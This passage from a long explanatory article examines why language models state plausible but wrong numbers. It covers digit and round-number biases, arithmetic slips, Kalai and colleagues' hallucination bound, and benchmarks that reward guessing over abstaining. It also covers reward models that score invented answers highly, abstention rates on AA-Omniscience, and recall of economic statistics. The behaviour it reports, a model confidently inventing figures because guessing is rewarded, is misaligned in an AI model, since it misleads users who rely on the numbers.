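| Qwen2.5-7B, linear equations | 15.85%, 14.13% | 5.05% | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sequences | 14.06%, 12.43% | 4.73% | +1.34 |

On sequences, Mistral-7B had the largest fall in accuracy in the whole test and Qwen2.5-7B had the largest rise. In one corrected case, a model had worked out that $k$ was 5856 divided by 366 but written 161 instead of 16. Shao and colleagues checked the corrected answers by hand, found that most had contained a wrong small digit, and concluded that the bias helps to cause errors. But on linear equations, Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.68 points after correcting 5.05% of its answers, so about 4.4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. The bias may explain some errors, but removing it this way is hardly a remedy. The researchers don't claim that the training text caused the bias, which they could establish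 only by training models on different text.

The models in these tests have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer ones have replaced them. The tasks test arithmetic, not recall. A preference for small digits is also different from a preference for believable values. If a model changes a benchmark score from 92.4% to 12.4%, the new figure starts with a smaller digit, but most readers would find it less believable. For town populations, both preferences favor figures that begin with 1, because many real populations do. Benchmark scores in the nineties would better test which preference is stronger.

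### Formats and round numbers

Most of the figures people ask about follow a format. Graphics cards come in a few memory sizes, such as 8, 12, 16 and 24 GB, so few believable continuations remain after the first digit. Prices often end in 9, 99 or .99. Benchmark scores are commonly between 0 and 100, with one decimal place.

A figure's format can make it look more exact than what the model has learned. A model that has learned only that a card cost about $1,600 can write $1,599. If it has learned that a benchmark score was about 87%, it can write 87.3%, but if all ten digits are equally likely in that decimal place, the 3 has only a 10% chance of being right. Spithourakis and Riedel's smooth-curve model assigns one probability to the number of decimals and a separate one to the value at that precision. Ordinary language models don't separate the two, but they can also get the precision right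 without having learned the value.

Language models also tend to produce round numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), Ross and Lo had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 imaginary clients among investment products. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, although the instructions didn't ask for round numbers. If all whole percentages were equally common, only about 20% would be multiples of 5. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63% to 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models but only to 96% for the older GPT-4o. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar pattern in essay grades, which clustered on multiples of 5, with 65 out of 100 the most common.

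When asked for a random number, instruction-tuned models reverse this habit and avoid multiples of 10. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities that open models gave to each whole number in ranges up to 100. Models that had only been pretrained gave multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times the probability that an even spread would give (leaving out the ends of the range). After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, this fell to between 0.00 and 0.12 times.

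So models seem to give the kind of number that people expect, rather than simply preferring round ones. People expect a round number for a share of savings and an uneven one for a random pick. This resembles plausibility bias, but these questions have no true answer for the model to shift away from. If models do the same with factual figures, they might round a figure that people usually quote roughly and add a decimal to one that people usually quote exactly.

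### Why miscalculated figures look right

A faulty calculation can produce a believable figure even without any pull toward typical values. For example, 347 × 286 is 99,242. Rounding the factors to 350 and 290 gives an answer of around 100,000, and the last digit must be 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. The middle digits are harder because they depend on several smaller products and the carries between them. A model that gets the easy parts right and a middle digit wrong might write 99,842, which has the right size and the right last digit. Multiplication was a known weakness of earlier models. Zausinger and colleagues, citing work by Dziri and others, wrote that language models notoriously struggled even with three-digit numbers.

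Models appear to work out the size and the last digit of a sum separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarises a finding from the same year that one pathway in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum's rough size and another worked out its last digit. For 347 + 231, the first pathway might place the answer between 572 and 581, and the second would give 8. Only 578 fits both. If the rough estimate were ten too high, the same process would give 588, which is wrong but has the correct last digit.

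*Modular Arithmetic* found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a model whose prediction was often within 10 of the right answer partway through the network, before later layers refined it.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a test with 5,000 sums of seven numbers, in which most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across tests with four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. A wrong sum therefore looked much like the right one, even when it was off by 100.

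The tokeniser can make such errors more likely. Llama 3.1 splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 98765 into 987 and 65, so the first token starts at the millions in one number and at the tens of thousands in the other. Commas, as in 1,234,567 and 98,765, make the groups line up from the right. *Tokenization counts* found that adding commas greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that step-by-step methods could recover the lost accuracy without commas.

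These error rates shouldn't be applied to current models, because the studies tested older ones. Reasoning models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many chatbots can run code, which should remove most slips in carrying digits. But written steps give a model more chances to miscopy a number. In one example from *Benford's Curse*, a model correctly reached −5240 = 524$p$ and then wrote −5241 on the next line.

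Having a model write code also doesn't prevent errors made before the calculation. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write programs for four of their benchmarks, so a computer did the arithmetic. After ordinary training, the model solved 81.4% of a set of school problems but only 51.0% of the problems with simultaneous equations, presumably because it often set them up wrongly. If a model recalls the price of a $1,599 card as $1,499, a program will correctly calculate that twelve cards cost $17,988, which is $1,200 too low.

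## Why the model gives a figure instead of saying it does not know

A model with only vague information about a card's price can write "I don't know" as easily as "$1,499", since both are sequences of tokens. Yet DeepSeek-V3 kept guessing at Adam Kalai's birthday when told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. All three gave believable but wrong answers, with made-up titles and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

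Kalai and colleagues explain this behaviour in two steps. Pretraining makes some errors almost unavoidable, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

A model that responded to every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly, so the pretraining loss would push it towards giving answers.

To work out how many of those answers must be wrong, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements that is half true and half random errors. A language model can sort it without further training if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that can't sort the statements well will also write false ones:

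$$\text{rate of wrong statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting errors}$$

Since birthdays follow no pattern, the model can tell correct ones from incorrect ones only if it has learned them. A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate the share it hasn't learned. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears exactly once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays don't appear in the training text at all. The model can only guess those, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model may well answer correctly about some of the people whose birthday appears once, as those birthdays are counted only to estimate how many others are missing.

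The full result has some correction terms:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts seen once, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. For a birthday, $E = 364$, so with 100 million examples and $s = 20\%$, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$.

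The bound is useless for memory sizes. If a category has five sizes, each question has four wrong answers, so the second term is 50% and the bound falls below zero. The theorem also assumes that all answers are equally likely, and memory sizes are not. A companion result shows that with five equally likely answers, a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 16%, because a blind guess is right one time in five. The argument therefore fits prices, dates and exact scores much better than attributes with only a few possible values.

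The bound also doesn't mean that finished chatbots must make errors. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise reduce the loss. But post-training could produce a model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Such a model has a large $\delta$, so the bound doesn't force it to make errors. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards, so post-training can move a model away from calibration, though not necessarily towards abstention.

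### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but this may be less than it gives for a decent answer containing an error.

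They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) The average scores for guesses of different quality are:

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 50%) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 75%) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 90%) |
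|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | −0.96 | −2.92 | −8.80 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2% row could be an exact price and the 40% row a memory size. Without a penalty, the model should state both.

Right-or-wrong marking also affects which figure the model should state. In the earlier example, the model barely remembers a 20 GB card and gives 16 GB, the typical size, a probability of 32% and the true size 24%. Answering 16 GB therefore has the best expected score. "Somewhere between 16 and 24 GB" would be more honest and probably more useful, but it usually gets no credit. A near miss gets no credit either, even under the proposed penalties. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors alike, so a price that is wrong by a dollar is marked the same as one that is wrong by a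 thousand.

OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

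The peer-reviewed version of the theory adds an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would drop it. When the prompt stated how the answers would be marked, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.)

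The models abstained more when the prompt announced a larger penalty for errors, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The theory is weakest in the step from tests to training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and a developer could penalise errors in its own training whatever the public leaderboards do. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that OpenAI had already done something like this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory also names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them empirically.

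### Changing the reward and nothing else

An older experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, comes closer to separating them. They took one pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, and varied only how they trained it afterwards. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before this extra training. Then they examined the trained models' answers to increasingly unfamiliar new questions.

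The first test used multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C. One model was trained on each version, and both were then tested on new questions. Both favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar. When it was unfamiliar, the first model drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards half B and half C.

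When the model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess". With ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar training questions.

A model can acquire fallback guesses this way as well as by learning the category distribution in pretraining. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of product questions with exact prices as answers, many of which the model never learned. The model can't work out those prices, but it can learn to answer questions about obscure products with a firm, ordinary-looking price. Kang and colleagues tested letters rather than prices, but the same reasoning applies.

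A model trained on trivia questions with their true answers gave more and more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, increasingly said that instead. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but they weren't linked to unfamiliarity, and it abstained equally often on all questions. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data therefore isn't enough, because they have to be attached to the questions that this particular model can't answer.

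The last test used reinforcement learning. The model earned +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and it could also choose to abstain. With four options and no idea which is right, the average reward for guessing is

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

In one version, abstaining lost 3 points, just as a wrong answer did, so guessing was the better choice. The other version had no penalty for abstaining, which made it better than guessing. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed at random more often and the second abstained more often.

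The first version is equivalent to right-or-wrong marking, because abstaining is as bad as being wrong and any chance of success makes a guess worthwhile. In the second version, guessing is worthwhile only if $2p - 3(1-p)$ is above zero, which requires a confidence $p$ above 60%. This is Kalai's penalty with $t = 0.6$. So changing one number in the reward was enough to turn guesses into abstentions, although the model's pretrained knowledge was the same in both cases. The model is small and old, and the experiment doesn't show which rewards developers of current chatbots use.

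Developers often can't check every answer by hand, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Its scores can also be blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which all the unfamiliar responses were correct, and it then gave high scores to unfamiliar responses whether or not they were true. A reward model like this would encourage a language model to invent prices. The researchers also found that scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low.

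### A familiar name with an unfamiliar detail

A model that declines to answer unfamiliar questions must have some internal way of detecting that they are unfamiliar. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described part of such a mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features, patterns of activity inside the network that they could match to concepts.

This model seems to refuse by default. Any question from a user activates features that lead it to apologise for not being able to answer, unless features connected with well-known people and topics suppress them. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so it declined to say which sport he plays, but the name "Michael Jordan" suppressed the refusal and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly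 random sport, sometimes chess.

The same thing can apparently happen without interference. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But for Andrej Karpathy, who is famous in the field, it named a celebrated paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened the refusal even though it couldn't recall any of his papers, so it named the kind of paper he might have written.

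If product names work the same way, a question about an obscure detail of a famous product is especially risky. "RTX 5090" appears all over the web, so the name would suppress a refusal even if the question is about the weight of the card's box, which hardly any page mentions. The model would then give a weight that is believable for that kind of product. An obscure card might be safer to ask about, because its name would not suppress the refusal. This prediction is easy to test by asking about the same rarely mentioned attribute for famous and obscure cards and counting how often the model declines to answer.

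The account is also incomplete. The researchers had to change the features' activity by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

### Is the problem in the marking or in the model?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive theory altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, always has to produce a next token, so it never chooses between guessing and abstaining. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and carry no information about whether a statement is true. Better marking could therefore change the style of the answers but couldn't teach the model when to abstain. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the answer if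 the check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

Their first point is true but gives their conclusion little support, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. They accept that a model can learn to write it, but only as one more pattern. Whether a model can learn to write it in the right places is an empirical question, and the trivia experiment is evidence that it can. Llama 2 7B abstained more on new questions that were less familiar, which requires some internal signal of familiarity. Their successful database check shows that looking things up works where the database covers the claim, but not that training can't reduce errors elsewhere.

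A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because the signal seems to track familiarity, and the Karpathy example shows that what is familiar can be false. Rewarding abstention may therefore do little to prevent a familiar but wrong figure, such as last year's price.

Another objection comes from computability theory. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and others that no language model can give the true answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The disagreement is mostly about how to define hallucination. If every failure to give the true answer counts, then "I don't know" presumably counts too. But someone about to order twelve graphics cards would treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong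 figure.

Missing knowledge is also only part of the explanation. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines cases where a model assigns substantial probability to the right answer but writes a wrong one, and finds that larger models do this too. With the 20 GB card, for example, the model assigns the true size a probability of 24% but answers 16 GB. Whether such a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, but saying that it simply doesn't know would be misleading.

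### Do people prefer typical answers?

Post-training often relies on people who compare or rate answers. If they tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, they could teach the model to give typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They model the rating of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

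where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\pi$ is the probability that a pretrained model gives it, which stands in for how typical it is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favour typical text beyond what its quality deserves.

*Verbalized Sampling* measured $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

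Under a standard form of reinforcement learning, this preference sharpens the model's probabilities. Among answers of equal real quality, the new probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Take the memory sizes from the earlier example, with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and let $\gamma = 2$. The most common size, 16 GB, rises from 40% to 56%, and the rarest, 20 GB, falls from 5% to 0.9%.

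Sharpening can't change which answer is most likely, so it doesn't affect a program that always picks that answer. When a program samples its answers, sharpening makes typical figures more frequent and guesses harder to spot. In this example, two independent guesses agree 28.5% of the time before sharpening and 42% afterwards, so a safeguard that abstains only when two answers disagree would let more guesses through.

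This argument assumes the answers are equally good, which is reasonable for jokes but not for memory sizes. A card has one correct size, and a rater who knows it should mark the others down. But raters who don't check figures would treat a right and a wrong one as equally good, and could then choose the more typical one. The HelpSteer comparison doesn't show how often this happens, because it used only pairs with equal correctness ratings. A direct test would show raters a correct answer with an unusual number and an otherwise identical answer with a typical but wrong one.

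The evidence on numbers is otherwise indirect. *Verbalized Sampling* mainly covers stories, jokes, simulated conversations and questions with many valid answers, plus a test with random numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when they should have chosen evenly among several. In some cases the preferred option's score was more than 14 points ahead, which the softmax turns into odds of over a million to one, and even at a temperature of 2 the odds would be over a thousand to one. The study links this to instruction tuning, but again no option was more correct than another.

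*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' outputs can also be too varied rather than too narrow, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias in ratings may contribute to plausible wrong figures, but none of these studies shows that it makes models' factual numbers more typical.

### How often current models abstain

Some developers have changed how their models behave when unsure. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so this is Kalai's scheme with a penalty of 1. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial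 Analysis.

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The first three rows below use figures that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026. The last two come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. All percentages are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
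|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

Accuracy hardly changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but wrong answers fell by almost half, mostly because the newer model declined to answer questions that the older one got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a language model can't learn when to abstain, although we can't tell from the scores what Google changed.

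Which model ranks first still depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, nine points above Gemini 4 Carbon. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 44 and Fable 5.1 about 2, if neither changed its answers. When Fable 5.1 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one about two times in three.

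Frequent abstention also makes a model less useful. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the last column, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. It can therefore have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and it gave no full answer to about half. On the older version in September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly everything. The benchmark covers facts of every kind, so these rates may differ for prices and specifications.

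## How accurately models recall published statistics, and which way they err

Official statistics are a good test of both claims about plausibility. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate for a given quarter, and the rates for other quarters show which values are typical. Researchers have asked models for many thousands of such figures. Most researchers measured how far off the answers were, but fewer recorded the direction of the error.

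### Four American series

In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without access to search. They asked for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s on unemployment, consumer price inflation, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and industrial production, requesting each figure ten times and averaging the answers. Their first prompts often produced ranges or no answer, so they told the model to give a single number and to estimate if unsure. The errors therefore include guesses that the model might otherwise have withheld.

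Each cell in the table shows the average error (the model's estimate minus the true value), followed by the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large errors. Both are in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | +0.08, 0.36 | +0.66, 1.46 | +0.53, 3.68 | −3.95, 13.45 |
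| 1970s | +0.12, 0.27 | +0.98, 1.19 | −0.01, 3.54 | −2.02, 7.59 |
| 1990s | −0.01, 0.08 | +0.01, 0.23 | +0.38, 1.12 | −2.33, 3.74 |
| 2010s | −0.03, 0.07 | +0.06, 0.15 | +0.24, 1.07 | +0.82, 2.60 |

Claude recalled recent unemployment rates to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Its figures for GDP growth followed booms and recessions but missed many quarterly swings, and its figures for industrial production missed almost all of them. Errors were larger for early decades, which may reflect a shortage of old text, but Crane and colleagues point out that the economy was also more volatile then. A model that always gave a smoothed figure would make larger errors in volatile decades even if it had learned every decade equally well.

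A pull towards typical values doesn't fully explain the inflation errors. It could explain why Claude tended to overestimate low inflation for years before 1990. But Claude's estimates for the 1970s were also about a percentage point too high on average, when inflation was already far above its long-run average.

GDP growth is a clearer case. For 1980 to 2019, the straight line that best predicts Claude's estimate of the revised figure from the true one is

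$$\text{estimate} = 0.995 + 0.753 \times \text{true growth}$$

A quarter with 8% growth gets an estimate of about 7.0%, and a quarter in which the economy shrank at a rate of 4% gets about −2.0%. This is the shrinkage toward the average described earlier, plus an overestimate of about 0.3 points. Because of the overestimate, the estimate matches the true value at 4% growth rather than at the average of about 2.7%. A quarter with 3% growth therefore gets an estimate that is slightly too high and farther from the average than the true value.

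Plausibility bias in the full sense also requires the estimates to be more typical than the true values. They were, but only slightly. The slope of the line and the closeness of its fit imply that the standard deviation of the estimates was about 89% of that of the true values. Shrinkage reduced the spread of the estimates, but random errors restored much of it. The difference would be even smaller for single answers, which are noisier than averages of ten.

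### Figures that nobody published

Crane and colleagues describe two ways Claude may have arrived at its GDP figures. The first is mixing different releases of the same figure. The US government publishes an initial estimate of each quarter's growth and then revises it, sometimes several times. News reports mostly cover the initial estimate, and much of the text that mentions a quarter's growth doesn't identify the release.

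The researchers found the weighted average of the two published figures that came closest to Claude's estimates. When they asked for the revised figure, this average put 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first release. When they asked for the first release, it put 66% on the first release and 34% on the revised figure.

Suppose the first release said 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. With these weights, the model would give

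$$0.59 \times 3.0 + 0.41 \times 2.0 \approx 2.6$$

when asked for the revised figure, and about 2.3 when asked for the first release. The government never published 2.6% or 2.3% for that quarter. Yet both figures would look right to someone who remembered that growth was "between two and three per cent".

The weights don't prove that Claude blends the figures within a single answer. If it answered 3.0% in six runs out of ten and 2.0% in the other four, the average would also be 2.6%. The weights would also look similar if it recalled the wrong release in about 40% of quarters and the right one in the rest. Every answer would then be a figure the government published, and the wrong ones would be misattributed. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the individual answers, but the paper reports averages.

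Mixing the first and revised releases doesn't explain the shrinkage either. When both published figures for a quarter were one point higher, Claude's estimate was only about 0.86 points higher for the revised figure and 0.71 for the first release.

The second pattern, mixing neighbouring quarters, would produce shrinkage. Suppose growth was 1.0%, 5.0% and 3.0% in three successive quarters, and the model gives half the weight to the quarter in question and a quarter to each neighbour. For the middle quarter it would give

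$$0.25 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 5.0 + 0.25 \times 3.0 = 3.5$$

Again, nobody published 3.5% for any of the three quarters, but it fits easily into the series. The peak has simply become lower.

To test for this, Crane and colleagues told Claude not to use any data from after the quarter in question. They then calculated the surprise in the next quarter's growth, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If Claude used no later data, its errors should be unrelated to this surprise. A simple comparison found no relation, but after the researchers controlled for the forecast and for growth in the same and earlier quarters, a surprise of one point was associated with an estimate 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. With 2020 included, the relation disappeared. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

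The same calculation hints more strongly at smoothing. With the other quarters, the forecast and the surprise held constant, one extra point of growth in the quarter itself raised Claude's estimate by only 0.23 points in the earlier period and 0.49 in the later one. The rest of the estimate depended on something else, plausibly neighbouring quarters.

If models smooth the figures they recall towards those of nearby periods, the recalled figures would shift towards what was typical at the time, which may not be typical of the whole series. During a long period of high inflation, for example, smoothing would replace one high figure with another. Tests for displacement should therefore check for shifts towards both the long-run median and the average of nearby periods.

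A mistake about a publication date shows more clearly how a model can favor a typical value. The researchers asked Claude which month's figures were the latest available on a given day. For early January 2015, it answered confidently that the December jobs report was already out. The report normally appears on a Friday in the first week of the month, which would have been 2 January, but that month the government published it on 9 January. Claude seems to have applied the usual schedule without accounting for the exception. Such errors were rare for any one series, but across 13 monthly indicators over 60 weeks, there were errors on 20.2% of days, meaning that most answers for at least one indicator cited figures that had not yet been published.

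### Exact recall beside rough guesses

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) report much better recall for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They set the temperature to zero and compared its answers with published figures from before and after that date. The table gives the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

| Figure requested | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
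|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Housing starts | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Monthly change in payrolls | 66.3% | 97.4% |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.8% | 20.5% |

The later period is short, with only 6 quarters of GDP and 17 months of the other economic figures. The GDP result is also hard to compare with Claude's, because the models, prompts and error measures all differ.

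GPT-4o's errors in recalling monthly payroll changes all come from the earlier months, where they averaged about 90%. For the last nine years before the cutoff, the average error was 0.00%. The 90% may overstate how far off the model was, because the monthly change is sometimes close to zero, and then even a small miss is a large percentage error. If employers added 10,000 jobs and the model says 50,000, the error is 400%. Over the whole period before the cutoff, GPT-4o correctly placed the change above or below 200,000 in 96% of months.

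So a model can recall one part of a series exactly and another only roughly. The earlier account of memory strength would predict this if recent payroll reports appear in far more online text than those of the 1990s. The average error over the whole series then describes neither part. For example, nine exact answers and one that is 6% off have the same average error as ten answers that are each 0.6% off.

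A model can have a small average error without recalling exact figures. Researchers asked GPT-4o for S&P 500 closing values from after its training cutoff, which it couldn't have learned, and gave it the closes of the two previous days. Its average error was 0.64%, almost the same as its 0.61% before the cutoff without any hints. It could do this by staying close to the last value. But its answers moved in the right direction from one day to the next 81% of the time when it was recalling and 54% when it was guessing from nearby values. A wrong figure for a slow-moving quantity will therefore usually be close to the truth, even if the model remembers only the approximate level.

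Averaging errors with their signs can hide a pull towards typical values, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's average error for unemployment, inflation, GDP growth and interest rates before the cutoff was within 0.01 points of zero. But a model that turned 3% into 4% and 7% into 6% would also have an average error of zero, although both errors are towards the middle. After the cutoff, nearly all the errors in the stock indices were in one direction. The average S&P 500 error was −16.8% with its sign and 16.9% without, so almost every answer was too low. Outdated figures would produce this pattern in a rising market, without any pull towards typical values.

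Recalled share prices can also err consistently in one direction without being pulled toward the middle. GPT-4o's month-end prices were on average 35% too low for Apple and 26% too low for Microsoft, but its prices for Meta were off by only 0.4% in either direction. Lopez-Lira and colleagues connect this with the length of each company's price history. Stock splits are another possible cause. When a company splits its shares, price histories usually reduce earlier prices to match. Apple split its shares four times in this period and Meta never did. If the model recalled adjusted prices and the researchers' data held the original ones, its answers would be far too low for Apple and right for Meta, and the low figures would be misattributed. Giving the model the two previous month-end prices, which would also show whether the prices were adjusted, reduced the average error for Apple from 36%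 to 6%.

For ordinary companies, errors in the last ten years before the cutoff averaged 15% for the smallest fifth and 3% for the largest. The recalled prices for the smallest were 4% too high on average. Shares in small companies tend to be low-priced, so the model may have shifted its answers towards a typical share price. But average percentage errors tend to be positive even without such a shift. If a model doubles half of the prices and halves the others, its errors of +100% and −50% average +25%, although they average zero on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4o gave no price in 36% of cases for the smallest companies over the full period from 1990, so the published errors for that period leave out many of the hardest questions.

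### Errors by country

Comparisons between countries have a natural centre, the median country, which should make displacement easy to measure. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions, in about 200 countries. They defined the error as

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the model's figure and the true one. The average was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 0.316 means that the larger of the two numbers is about 1.5 times the smaller, and an error of 0.461 means about 1.9 times.

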